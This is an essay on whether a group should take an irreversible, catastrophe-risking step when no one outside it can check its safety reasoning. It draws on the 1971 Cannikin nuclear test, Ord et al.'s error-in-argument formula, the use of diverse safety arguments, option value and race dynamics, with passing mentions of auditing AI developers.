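# Proceeding on irreversible projects when independent expert review is unavailable

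## The decision, and why outside review can be missing

An irreversible project includes a step whose worst outcome nobody could repair or reverse. Before taking such a step, a careful group builds a safety argument, the chain of theory, modelling and calculation from which it concludes that the step is safe enough. Normally somebody else checks the argument, because people are bad at finding flaws in their own reasoning. Sometimes nobody outside the group can check it, so the group has to decide whether to proceed using only its own work, and how much evidence should be enough. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 were in roughly this position, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now face similar decisions.

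### The Cannikin test

Much of the paperwork from a less famous case is public. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Final Environmental Statement* (1971) described a plan to explode a nuclear device of just under five megatons about 6,000 feet beneath Amchitka, an island in the Aleutian chain off Alaska. The explosion, code-named Cannikin, was meant to test the warhead of an anti-missile system. Critics feared that it might set off a great earthquake or a tsunami, or leak radioactive water into the sea. The commission expected no significant harm from the shaking. Justice William O. Douglas later complained that this conclusion rested on little more than the word of a panel of the commission's own scientific consultants.

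Eight environmental groups sued. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) recounts that the government had been running two reviews at once, the public statement and a secret study for a committee of the National Security Council. The journal judged the secret study to be more probing and critical. Five days before the blast, a judge released some of the secret memoranda and withheld others. Two days later, the court of appeals said that the public statement appeared to fall short of the law, but that it could not work through the technical material in the time left.

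The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court on the morning of the test, 6 November 1971. The government's lawyer, Erwin Griswold, told the justices that the device was already deep in a plugged hole and "irretrievable", according to the transcript of *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* (1971). The test could still be halted until 12:30. After that the crew would have to switch off the pumps that kept the device working, and then either fire it that afternoon or abandon the project. Griswold also argued that nothing in the law required the environmental statement "to be right". The justices voted four to three not to stop the test. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the device, the go-ahead came over a White House telephone hotline at 6:30 a.m. on Amchitka (12:30 p.m. in Washington).

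The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cannikin D+30 Day Report* (1972) records no large triggered earthquake, no measurable tsunami and no release of radioactivity. This supports the safety argument less than it seems to, because even if the true chance of a disaster had been one in fifty, the test would still have ended without one forty-nine times out of fifty. A report written after thirty days also could not settle the dispute over whether leaking groundwater would take years or centuries to reach the sea.

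Congress debated the funding for Cannikin, and President Nixon approved the test. But few people could both follow the seismology and see all of the evidence, and nearly all of them worked for the government or advised it.

### What makes a step irreversible, and its safety hard to verify

People who call an act irreversible usually mean more than that time runs one way, which is true of every act. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. The most useful definition for a group with a decision to make comes from *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2018): a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if whatever can be done is not enough.

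The words "not enough" make irreversibility a matter of degree. A driver who dents a neighbour's car can pay to have it fully repaired. Someone who fells a hundred-year-old oak can plant another, which repairs part of the loss for people not yet born. Someone who burns the only copy of a dead parent's letters can't repair any of the loss. A project's place on this scale depends on its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Cannikin was expected to leave a cavity under a remote island, which the country could live with, but a tsunami that drowned people would have been as irreversible as burning the letters.

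A project can also become irreversible in stages. At Amchitka, the crew could still choose not to fire the device for days after they could no longer retrieve it, and each stage increased what they would lose by stopping. A group that plans to have its reasoning checked just before the final step may find that it has already committed most of what the project requires.

Reasoning is hard to verify, as the term is used here, when there is no easy way to test its conclusion without taking the step. Anyone can test whether a key fits a lock, and engineers can park loaded lorries on a new bridge before they open it. The closest the Atomic Energy Commission could come to such a test before Cannikin was Milrow, a calibration shot of about one megaton that it fired on the same island in October 1969. Milrow was informative, since most of the peak ground motions recorded near Cannikin fell within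 or slightly above the range predicted from it.

The one-megaton test could not settle the most serious worry, though. Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, had pointed out in one of the secret memoranda that great earthquakes seemed to build up from series of smaller shocks, so a big enough explosion might cross a threshold that smaller ones had not reached. A one-megaton shot that triggered nothing could not show whether such a threshold lay somewhere between one megaton and five. Small trials are good for checking the parts of a safety argument that scale smoothly. The only way to check the other parts beforehand is for somebody to go through the reasoning.

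### Four conditions of independent review

In an independent review, competent people who have no stake in the result examine that reasoning, can see the evidence and are allowed to report what they find. A review can fail if any one of these four conditions is missing. This definition is close to the peer-review rules that the White House budget office set for US agencies in the Federal Register (2005).

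The budget office ranks expertise first. The Cannikin judges had no stake in the bomb and were completely free to speak, but they could not judge the seismology and did not claim to. They could instead ask whether the public statement mentioned the scientists who disagreed, which is much easier than judging whether those scientists were correct. Competent reviewers can also miss errors outside their own fields. A good seismologist may approve a bad groundwater model, so the rules call for reviewers from every discipline the document draws on, and for people trained in mathematics and statistics wherever it relies on models.

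A reviewer who had no hand in the work can still have a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites the standard examples from other industries. Boeing certified too much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes, and accounting scandals such as Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. NASA, which has a programme for independently checking its software, also asks for managerial independence, meaning that the checkers choose which parts to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. Even a reviewer with no financial interest isn't usefully independent if the project team steers them towards the sound parts of the argument.

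Ordinary scientific refereeing is often inadequate because journals frequently do not give referees the underlying data or models. For their most influential assessments, American agencies must give reviewers enough information to understand the data, procedures and assumptions behind the main findings. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly had only the same access as ordinary users.

Reviewers must also be free to report publicly what they find. Train was well informed, worked outside the Atomic Energy Commission and was plainly worried. He wrote that nobody could yet put a number on the probability of a tsunami. David Sive, the lawyer for the environmental groups, told the justices that, by the Geological Survey's estimate, water might reach the sea at 100,000 times the permitted level of radioactivity. The public statement gave a figure of 1,200 times. Train's warning and the Survey's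 estimate went to a closed committee, and the public had only the commission's reassuring version until the week of the test. The budget office's rules guard against this by requiring agencies to publish the reviewers' report, including any dissent, and a written reply to it for the most influential assessments.

The four conditions are hard to satisfy together because they conflict. People become experts by working in a field, where they also acquire friends, grants and opinions. Reviewers who get deep access usually have to promise silence. The budget office concedes that an agency may have to accept some conflict of interest to get the expertise it needs, and suggests disclosing the conflict. That seems right, and it suggests that any group that has had partial help should state which conditions the review met and which it missed, rather than just calling the work "externally reviewed".

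### Why the review may be missing

The oldest reason is secrecy. A state or an army doesn't want rivals to learn what it is building, and the American rules exempt some national-security information from peer review when review would interfere with secrecy or speed. But secrecy restricts the choice of reviewers more than it prevents review. Train's memorandum shows that an official outside the weapons programme could produce serious criticism in secret, and the same American rules allow rigorous, confidential review.

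A second reason is that too few people are competent to review the work. In a new field, the people who can follow the calculation may mostly be those who made it, their former students and their competitors. This problem recurs in debates over dangerous virus research. It is probably the hardest obstacle to remove, since there may be no independent specialist to hire, although a group that starts early can often train a good outsider from a neighbouring field.

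Of the reasons outside review can be missing, lack of time is the one groups most often create themselves. Some emergencies are real, and a health agency shouldn't delay an urgent warning to wait for referees' comments. In ordinary projects, however, groups tend to cut back on checking to meet a deadline. In a study of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when more are needed.

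Publishing a safety argument can also help someone do harm, if it explains how a pathogen spreads or how to get around a safeguard. Unlike ordinary secrecy, withholding this information protects everyone, not only its owner. The usual answer is to publish some of the material and withhold the rest. The UK AI Security Institute describes a proposal by its Canadian counterpart under which evaluators state openly what they planned to test and how, but withhold hazardous details such as data on chemical or biological weapons. A few trusted reviewers would still need to see those details, because otherwise nobody would have checked the most important part.

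The last reason is commercial interest. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports on a start-up that works on solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight away from the Earth, and wants to sell to governments. Critics warn of the risks. Any such company has a motive to convince the world that its product is safe and a motive to keep the formula from competitors. These motives conflict when an outsider asks to see the data. Companies have solved this problem when they wanted to. In mergers, for example, firms let small insulated teams study each other's confidential papers in closed "clean rooms" (*Frontier AI Auditing*).

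### Impossible or merely inconvenient

Most of these obstacles can be overcome with some sacrifice, and a group that says it *cannot* get a review is often unwilling to make that sacrifice. For example, at the Cannikin hearing, Griswold told the justices that bad weather would turn any delay into at least three days, that the odds of a malfunction would grow exponentially in the damp hole, and that the country might lose a year. Even if all of that was true, the commission had published its final statement only in June for a test in the autumn, and the government had spent much of October resisting the release of the memoranda. The commission's own statement had listed delay for further environmental study as an alternative. One justice remarked that anybody could read all the disputed documents in three hours at most.

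A proper review was merely inconvenient in August, but by the morning of 6 November it was close to impossible. Because waiting long enough can make an inconvenient review impossible, it makes sense to ask when the group first looked for a reviewer and what getting one then would have required. Similarly, under the American peer-review rules, a deadline that an agency has agreed to does not ordinarily excuse it from review, because the agency should have negotiated enough time. If the deadline cannot move, postponing the review is preferred to dropping it. That works for a document, which the agency can correct later, but with an irreversible step, the step itself is what needs to be postponed.

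*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies them access without adequate justification, as established auditing standards already provide. It seems fair to treat a small group the same way if it could have had a review and chose not to. Its safety argument may be sound, but outsiders have less reason to believe it.

The remaining groups are those that truly cannot get outside review, and for them much depends on who has to prove what. In the Cannikin litigation, going ahead was the default. The justices pressed Sive on whether the objectors had shown that they would probably win, and nobody asked the commission to show that the test was probably safe. The best-known statement of the opposite approach is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces. It holds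 that, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. People tend to remember the principle as stronger than it is. It rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't require a project to stop until someone has proved it safe. Stopping can also do harm. Griswold's last argument was that the country could not wait to learn what the test would show about its own deterrent. What must a group show before it takes an irreversible step on reasoning that nobody else has checked, and if it can't show it, is the default "do not proceed"?

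## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose a group without outside reviewers works carefully through the science and concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that going ahead on that basis would be naive, because the estimate holds only if the group's reasoning is sound. People make mistakes in their reasoning far more often than one time in a billion, so nearly all of the danger may come from the possibility that the group has made one.

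### The formula

The point takes one line of probability theory. Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the safety argument being sound. P(X) is the probability of X, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The chance of catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance that the argument is sound multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is sound. The second is the same product for the case where the argument is flawed. The group has calculated only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

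In an example from Ord and colleagues, the group puts P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They think catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the group's own estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed.

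More precision in the original calculation would barely help. If the group refined its physics until P(X|A) fell from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Even declaring a disaster impossible would only set P(X|A) to zero and leave the second part of the sum unchanged.

For ordinary risks, the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters little. A surgeon who puts the risk of an operation at 10% might have to revise it to 10.001%. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is also negligible, but the same extra chance of killing a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the courts and concludes that the upper bound on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, comes mostly from the chance that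 the safety assessment is flawed.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A flaw can occur in any of the three, so it helps to consider each when estimating the chance that the argument is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. They then build a model, which means deciding what the asteroid's position and speed are, and whether they can ignore the pull of the other planets. Finally they calculate whether it will hit. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most asteroids, but not for electrons in an atom.

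The chance that a safety argument is sound is the chance that its theory is adequate, times the chance that its model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that its calculations are correct, because all three must hold. Suppose a group is 99.9% sure of its theory, 99% sure of its model and 99.5% sure of its arithmetic. Its argument then has about a 1.6% chance of being flawed, and most of that comes from the model. Checking the model further would therefore be a better use of the group's time than rechecking the arithmetic.

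Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. A standard search routine in the programming language Java contained a bug that nobody found for nine years, because it appeared only when the routine searched very large lists. A project that uses a well-tested calculation in conditions where nobody has used it before could expose a similar hidden error.

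Models go wrong mostly because people leave things out, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb learned in 1954. People are also more likely to reach a particular answer if they hope for it when they build the model, so a group that wants its project to go ahead is more likely to conclude that the project is safe.

Theory errors are the hardest to find because everybody in the field shares them. For more than thirty years biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered. Ord and colleagues admit that his case blurs their distinction between theory and model errors, since the same omission today would count as a bad model. The categories are still useful for deciding whom to ask. A patient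 colleague can catch an arithmetic error, but recalculating wouldn't have settled the dispute before Cannikin, which was about the theory of how great earthquakes build up.

### How often people get it wrong

The one-in-a-thousand figure in the example was an illustration. To see whether it is realistic, Ord and colleagues collected several error rates from other fields, some of which are much more relevant to a small, careful group than others.

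Ord and colleagues begin with papers that journals retracted after publication. A study of the medical database MEDLINE found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

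Retractions now look like a poor measure of honest error, though. The paper relied on a finding that 62% of retractions were due to unintentional mistakes. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* quotes a later count by Fang and colleagues, which attributed only 21.3% of 2,047 retractions to error and 67.4% to misconduct. The raw rate has also risen about tenfold, to 6 in every 10,000 papers for 1999 to 2022, according to *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. But *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* recounts that a single publisher, Hindawi, retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023. Retractions of fake papers are little help to a group trying to judge its own risk of honest mistakes.

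Drug doses are a better comparison, because the people calculating them know that a mistake can kill someone. Across several studies, hospital staff made some kind of error in roughly 5% of drug administrations and got the dose itself wrong in about 1 to 2%. Ord and colleagues assume that people who assess catastrophic risks make fewer mistakes, because they are better at arithmetic and have more time, but probably not fewer by many orders of magnitude. They settle on one mistake per thousand simple calculations. A safety argument may contain dozens of these, and at that rate an argument with thirty has about a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake. They also try a rate of one in ten thousand on a collider safety argument of about that length, and even then the chance is 0.3%.

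They next cite a study which found that about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that the study had misused a statistical test when it separately claimed that the last digits of published numbers were suspiciously uneven. This did not affect the 11% figure, but Jeng pointed out that many of the flaws were trivial. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, then gathered more data and found that the digits were uneven after all, though probably not because of miscalculation. Everyone in the exchange was looking for statistical errors, yet Phillips and colleagues added that all of them, themselves included, had missed a relevant point that another statistician made later.

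*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports a much larger check, covering 16,695 articles. In 49.6% of them, at least one p-value (a standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) was inconsistent with the other numbers reported beside it. Only 1.4% of individual p-values were grossly inconsistent, but 12.9% of articles contained at least one that was, because small error rates per step add up over a whole paper.

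The most relevant evidence may come from physics and metrology, the science of measurement, where careful people report their uncertainty and others then measure the same thing. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements would disagree by more than five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. For the fundamental constants of physics, about 8% of comparisons did. In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was fifty standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the faulty assumption. Experience does seem to help, since six of the most active national laboratories had far fewer extreme disagreements on physical standards such as mass and length, although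 they did no better than others at chemical analysis.

These error rates may be too high or too low for a small group about to do something irreversible. Its members probably have more time than a nurse and more to lose than a psychologist publishing a paper, and many of the errors counted would never have changed a conclusion. On the other hand, their argument is likely to be longer and newer than a dose calculation, and they may badly want it to succeed. Scientists can correct a published measurement years later, but a correction is no use to a group that has already acted. Nobody has measured the rate of serious flaws in arguments of this kind. Between one in a thousand and a few in a hundred seems a reasonable starting point, and a group that claims to be more reliable than that should have to explain why.

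### What a second argument buys

If one safety argument might be flawed, the group can look for a second. Suppose that either argument, if sound, would be enough to show that the step is safe, and that each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are completely independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower than the chance with one argument.

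Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws are shared, meaning that a single mistake spoils both arguments because they rest on the same assumption, data or training. The chance of a shared flaw is then 0.1%. Each argument also has a 0.9% chance of a flaw of its own, and the chance that both do is about 0.008%. The chance that both arguments are flawed is therefore about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if the flaws were fully independent. The table shows the results for other cases and for a third argument of the same quality.

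| Share of flaws common to all the arguments | Chance that two arguments are both flawed | Chance that three arguments are all flawed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

When safety arguments share even a tenth of their flaws, a third argument adds almost no assurance. A group that has checked its work twice would do better to look for a check that rests on different assumptions.

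Engineers call this problem common cause failure, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures "from shared root causes". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) extends the idea from machines to arguments. In its example, each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and a 10% chance of being wrong even if its assumption is true. One such argument justifies 81% confidence. A second raises that to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, but only to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If the two assumptions are always true or false together, the second argument adds no confidence.

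Bloomfield and Littlewood also explain why full independence is implausible. Suppose engineers support a claim about some software with a statistical test and a mathematical proof that the program meets its written specification, then discover that the test didn't represent real use. They should become less sure of the proof too, since people who misunderstood how the system would be used may also have written the wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed a more detailed model of such a pair of arguments in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In one plausible case, the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In other cases, oddly, a second argument that fully supported the first left the assessor less confident overall, though Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens to real experts.

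For a small group, the second argument is usually a colleague redoing the work, which is good at catching slips. But if the colleague trained in the same laboratory and starts from the same data, the two analyses probably share more than a tenth of their possible mistakes.

### Objections

One could object that if the group's argument may be wrong, the true risk may be lower than the group thinks. Ord and colleagues reply that this would be a fair objection to a moderate estimate, but that there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so nearly any other value will be higher. The reply works for such tiny estimates, but it depends on disaster being more likely if the argument is flawed. That isn't always true, because someone can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. For example, a child's muddled proof that a kettle won't explode is no reason to think that it will.

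The weakest point in the method is that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is a guess. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand and a flawed argument means certain disaster, the total risk is about one in a thousand. If a flawed argument means only a one in a million chance of disaster, the total is about two in a billion, close to the original estimate of one in a billion. The famous figure of one in a million comes from choosing a value in between, one in a thousand.

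Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest quantity to estimate, so they ask how small it would have to be. For the collider, they suppose that society would tolerate a thousand expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think that anyone who wants to rely on so low a number should argue for it. That seems right, but it means that the formula can be used to show that a risk estimate of one in a billion is unsupported without establishing the actual risk. Any argument for a low P(X|not A) is in effect a second safety argument, which may share flaws with the first.

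A cautious assessor could assume the worst about what happens if a safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out how confident an expert would then need to be. Suppose an expert claims that a system's chance of failing when called upon is below y, but sees a probability x that this claim is false. If the system is certain to fail whenever the claim is false, the overall chance of failure could be as high as x + y − xy, which is always larger than x. To rely on a failure rate of one in a thousand, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure that the true rate is below one in ten thousand, and few people can honestly be that sure about anything new.

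One objection is that the method might forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't somehow destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry, known as Pascal's mugging after a thought experiment in which a stranger makes a threat so enormous that even a minuscule chance of its being true seems to justify handing over your wallet. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it doesn't cover a project where somebody can describe how the disaster might happen. In that case the method is supposed to count against going ahead, though a group may still proceed if the remaining risk is small enough for the stakes.

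They also say that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed, which would be "very big news". That conclusion is hasty. Once the stakes include every future generation, a vanishingly small probability can outweigh any ordinary benefit, and there is an active dispute over whether such probabilities should govern people's choices. So the objection fails for everyday acts and most projects, but it has some force when the probability is that small and the stakes are that large.

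Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong, and they apply their method to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one in a billion estimate should be taken at face value. If the other 10% goes to a risk of one in a million, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but the larger number dominates an average like this, so a crank with an alarming theory could use the same reply. Anyone who uses it has to give a reason for the 10%. Ord and colleagues can, because the evidence that experts make mistakes is overwhelming.

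### Why a conservative bound isn't enough

Groups that worry about their own errors often calculate a conservative bound, an estimate that replaces each unknown with the most dangerous value thought possible. If the project still looks safe under those values, it should be safer in reality. This is a sensible way to handle quantities that people know they don't know, such as the strength of a rock or the speed of a leak.

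A conservative bound gives no protection against a wrong theory, because the theory decides which quantities go into the calculation. Kelvin allowed for a range of ages for the Earth, but the top of his range was 40 million years, and the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He could have stretched every temperature in his calculation as far as he thought possible and still have left out radioactivity. In terms of the formula, a conservative bound makes P(X|A) more trustworthy but does not change P(X|not A). It can even do harm if it makes the group feel so safe that they stop looking for mistakes.

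Engineers sometimes add a margin to allow for the chance that their safety argument is wrong. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, and who may therefore feel entitled to treat it as certain that the rate is below one in a thousand. This hundredfold margin does not remove the 1% of doubt. If the system is certain to fail whenever the expert is wrong, the lowest failure rate the expert can safely claim is about one in a hundred.

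In ordinary engineering, experience with a system can reduce the doubt about an expert's judgment. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.0005. Before the system has run, the worst-case chance of failure is about 0.0105. After fifty representative uses without a failure, it drops to about 0.00057, because a system that was certain to fail would have failed by then. A group facing an irreversible step can test components and run smaller trials, but it can't collect this kind of evidence because it can't take the step itself fifty times.

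### What the theory cannot supply

To use any of this, a group needs to know how likely its argument is to be flawed, how likely disaster is if it is flawed, and how many flaws its checks share. The formula doesn't give these numbers, and the group can't get them from the safety argument either, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken. Bloomfield and Littlewood call putting values into their equations a "huge difficulty", and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging extremely small probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) doubt that confidence in a safety case can be reduced to a single measurement. They would have assessors consider separately how well the evidence supports the claim, what counts against it, and which doubts remain.

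However, a group that has to choose can't wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that there is no alternative to rough and contested expert estimates when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The group can still use rough numbers to see what its decision depends on. If its members would go ahead with a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw but stop at one in a hundred, they need evidence about how often people like them make mistakes, which more precise physics calculations won't provide.

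## What waiting is worth when a step cannot be undone

A group that doubts its own reasoning can often delay the step and try to learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". They developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about forests and roads, and it explains fairly precisely when a group should wait.

### Where the idea comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much the land is worth in its wild state. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. An owner who develops in the first period has no choice left in the second, while one who waits learns the land's true value at the start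 of the second period and can then pick the better use.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Leaving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, an owner who leaves the forest standing now but must decide today whether to clear it later should choose to keep it, which is worth 190 on average. An owner who can wait to learn what the forest contains before deciding will keep it in the good case and clear it in the bad one. That is worth 230 on average, and the extra 40 is the option value.

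In symbols, let K be the value of keeping the forest and C the value of clearing it later, and let E stand for the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

Option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

The first term is what the owner gets on average by choosing after the facts are in, and the second is what the owner gets by choosing now. The first can't be smaller, because an owner who has the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. Clearing the forest today could still be the right choice if a first season of farming paid well enough. But Arrow and Fisher showed that clearing it today has to be worth more than the usual calculation requires.

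Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Planners commonly replace each uncertain quantity with its average and treat that average as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. So a group can't dismiss the argument by saying it is more willing to take risks than other people.

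Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can build a factory at a cost it will never recover, and next year the price of the product will either rise or fall. By the ordinary test, the firm should build if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck showed that even when the factory passes this test, the firm may do better to wait and see how the price changes. Building now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and they count that lost chance as part of the factory's cost. Fisher proved that their option value has the same formula as the one for wild land, although the OECD chapter cites later work that treats the two as related but distinct.

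All of these results depend on an irreversible step, an uncertain payoff and, above all, a delay that brings information. If the decision maker learns nothing by waiting, Fisher writes, "nothing would be gained by postponing a decision". The original proofs also assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise linearly with the size of the project. Economists have argued since 1980 about how far the effect holds when the choice is how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are rather special. A group deciding whether to fire a device faces an all-or-nothing choice, so this dispute hardly affects its decision.

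The proofs show that option value is never negative, but they don't show how large it is. The OECD chapter found only a handful of estimates, and they vary a lot. For forests in Costa Rica, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over three quarters of what they would pay for cleaner water. A group therefore has to estimate option value using its own numbers.

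### A worked example

Suppose a project gains 100 if its safety argument is sound and loses 10,000 if the argument is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is 1%. The expected value of acting now is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1, slightly worse than the 0 from dropping the project.

Now suppose the group can wait for a check that catches only half of all flaws but never raises a false alarm. If the check finds a flaw, the group gives up and loses nothing. The chance of an undetected flaw is then 0.5%, so the project is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000, or 49. If the delay takes 5% off the value of everything that follows, waiting is worth about 47, whereas proceeding without the check has a slightly negative expected value.

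The result holds across a fair range of assumptions about the check. If the check also rejected one sound project in ten, waiting would still be worth about 37. If it caught only a tenth of flaws, waiting would be worth about 9. Waiting stops being better than dropping the project only if the check catches one flaw in a hundred or fewer.

Waiting can also be right when acting now looks attractive. With a 0.5% chance of a flaw, acting now is worth about 50, but waiting is worth about 71. Acting now is better only when the chance of a flaw is below roughly 0.1%. A small group's chance of a serious flaw is probably between 0.1% and a few percent, so waiting is better across nearly all of that range, at least with these stakes and this check.

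### When a rival may act first

Groups in a hurry often reply that if they wait, somebody worse will go first. Fear of a German atomic bomb led to this argument, and AI developers now make it about one another. The standard economic model comes from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985). As *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) summarises it, whoever goes first gains an advantage, so everyone moves earlier to avoid being beaten.

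Add a rival to the example, who may act during the wait without any check. Assume that the group shares fully in whatever good or harm the rival does, and that the group can stop the rival by acting first. Let q be the chance of being overtaken, and R the value of the rival's attempt. Waiting is then worth:

(1 − q) × 46.55 + q × R

If the rival is exactly as careful as the group, R is −1. Being overtaken then leaves the group with the same gamble as acting now, so waiting is still better. If the rival has a 3% chance of a flaw, R falls to −203, and waiting is better only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 19%.

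| Rival's chance of a flaw | Value of the rival's attempt | Waiting wins while the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 100% |
| 2% | −102 | 32% |
| 3% | −203 | 19% |
| 5% | −405 | 11% |
| 10% | −910 | 5% |

So the race argument can be correct, but only if a rival is both likely to act soon and noticeably more careless. This is easy to believe of a rival, especially for a group that wants to go ahead, so both estimates deserve at least as much scrutiny as the physics. The carelessness should also be of a kind that increases the risk in question. If the fear is that nature will behave in a way nobody expects, a rival building the same device from the same theory runs the same risk, however sloppy its laboratory.

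The case for acting first depends heavily on the assumption that doing so stops the rival. A country that tests a weapon may instead encourage its enemy to test one too. In that case the group has gained nothing by hurrying and has added its own 1% chance of disaster to the rival's 3%.

The assumption about shared gains has the opposite effect. If the group suffers from the rival's disasters but gets nothing from its successes, waiting for even an equally careful rival makes sense only while the chance of being overtaken is below about 32%. This is probably closer to how governments think in a war, and it means that groups can race towards an outcome that all of them would rather avoid. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect", through which the risk of disaster fails to halt a race once it has begun. A similar effect appears in the example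 if an equally careful rival is certain to go ahead, because acting and waiting are then both worth −1. The possible disaster is the same either way, so even a tiny prize for being first makes acting the better choice. The paper also notes that rivals facing enough uncertainty may all hold back.

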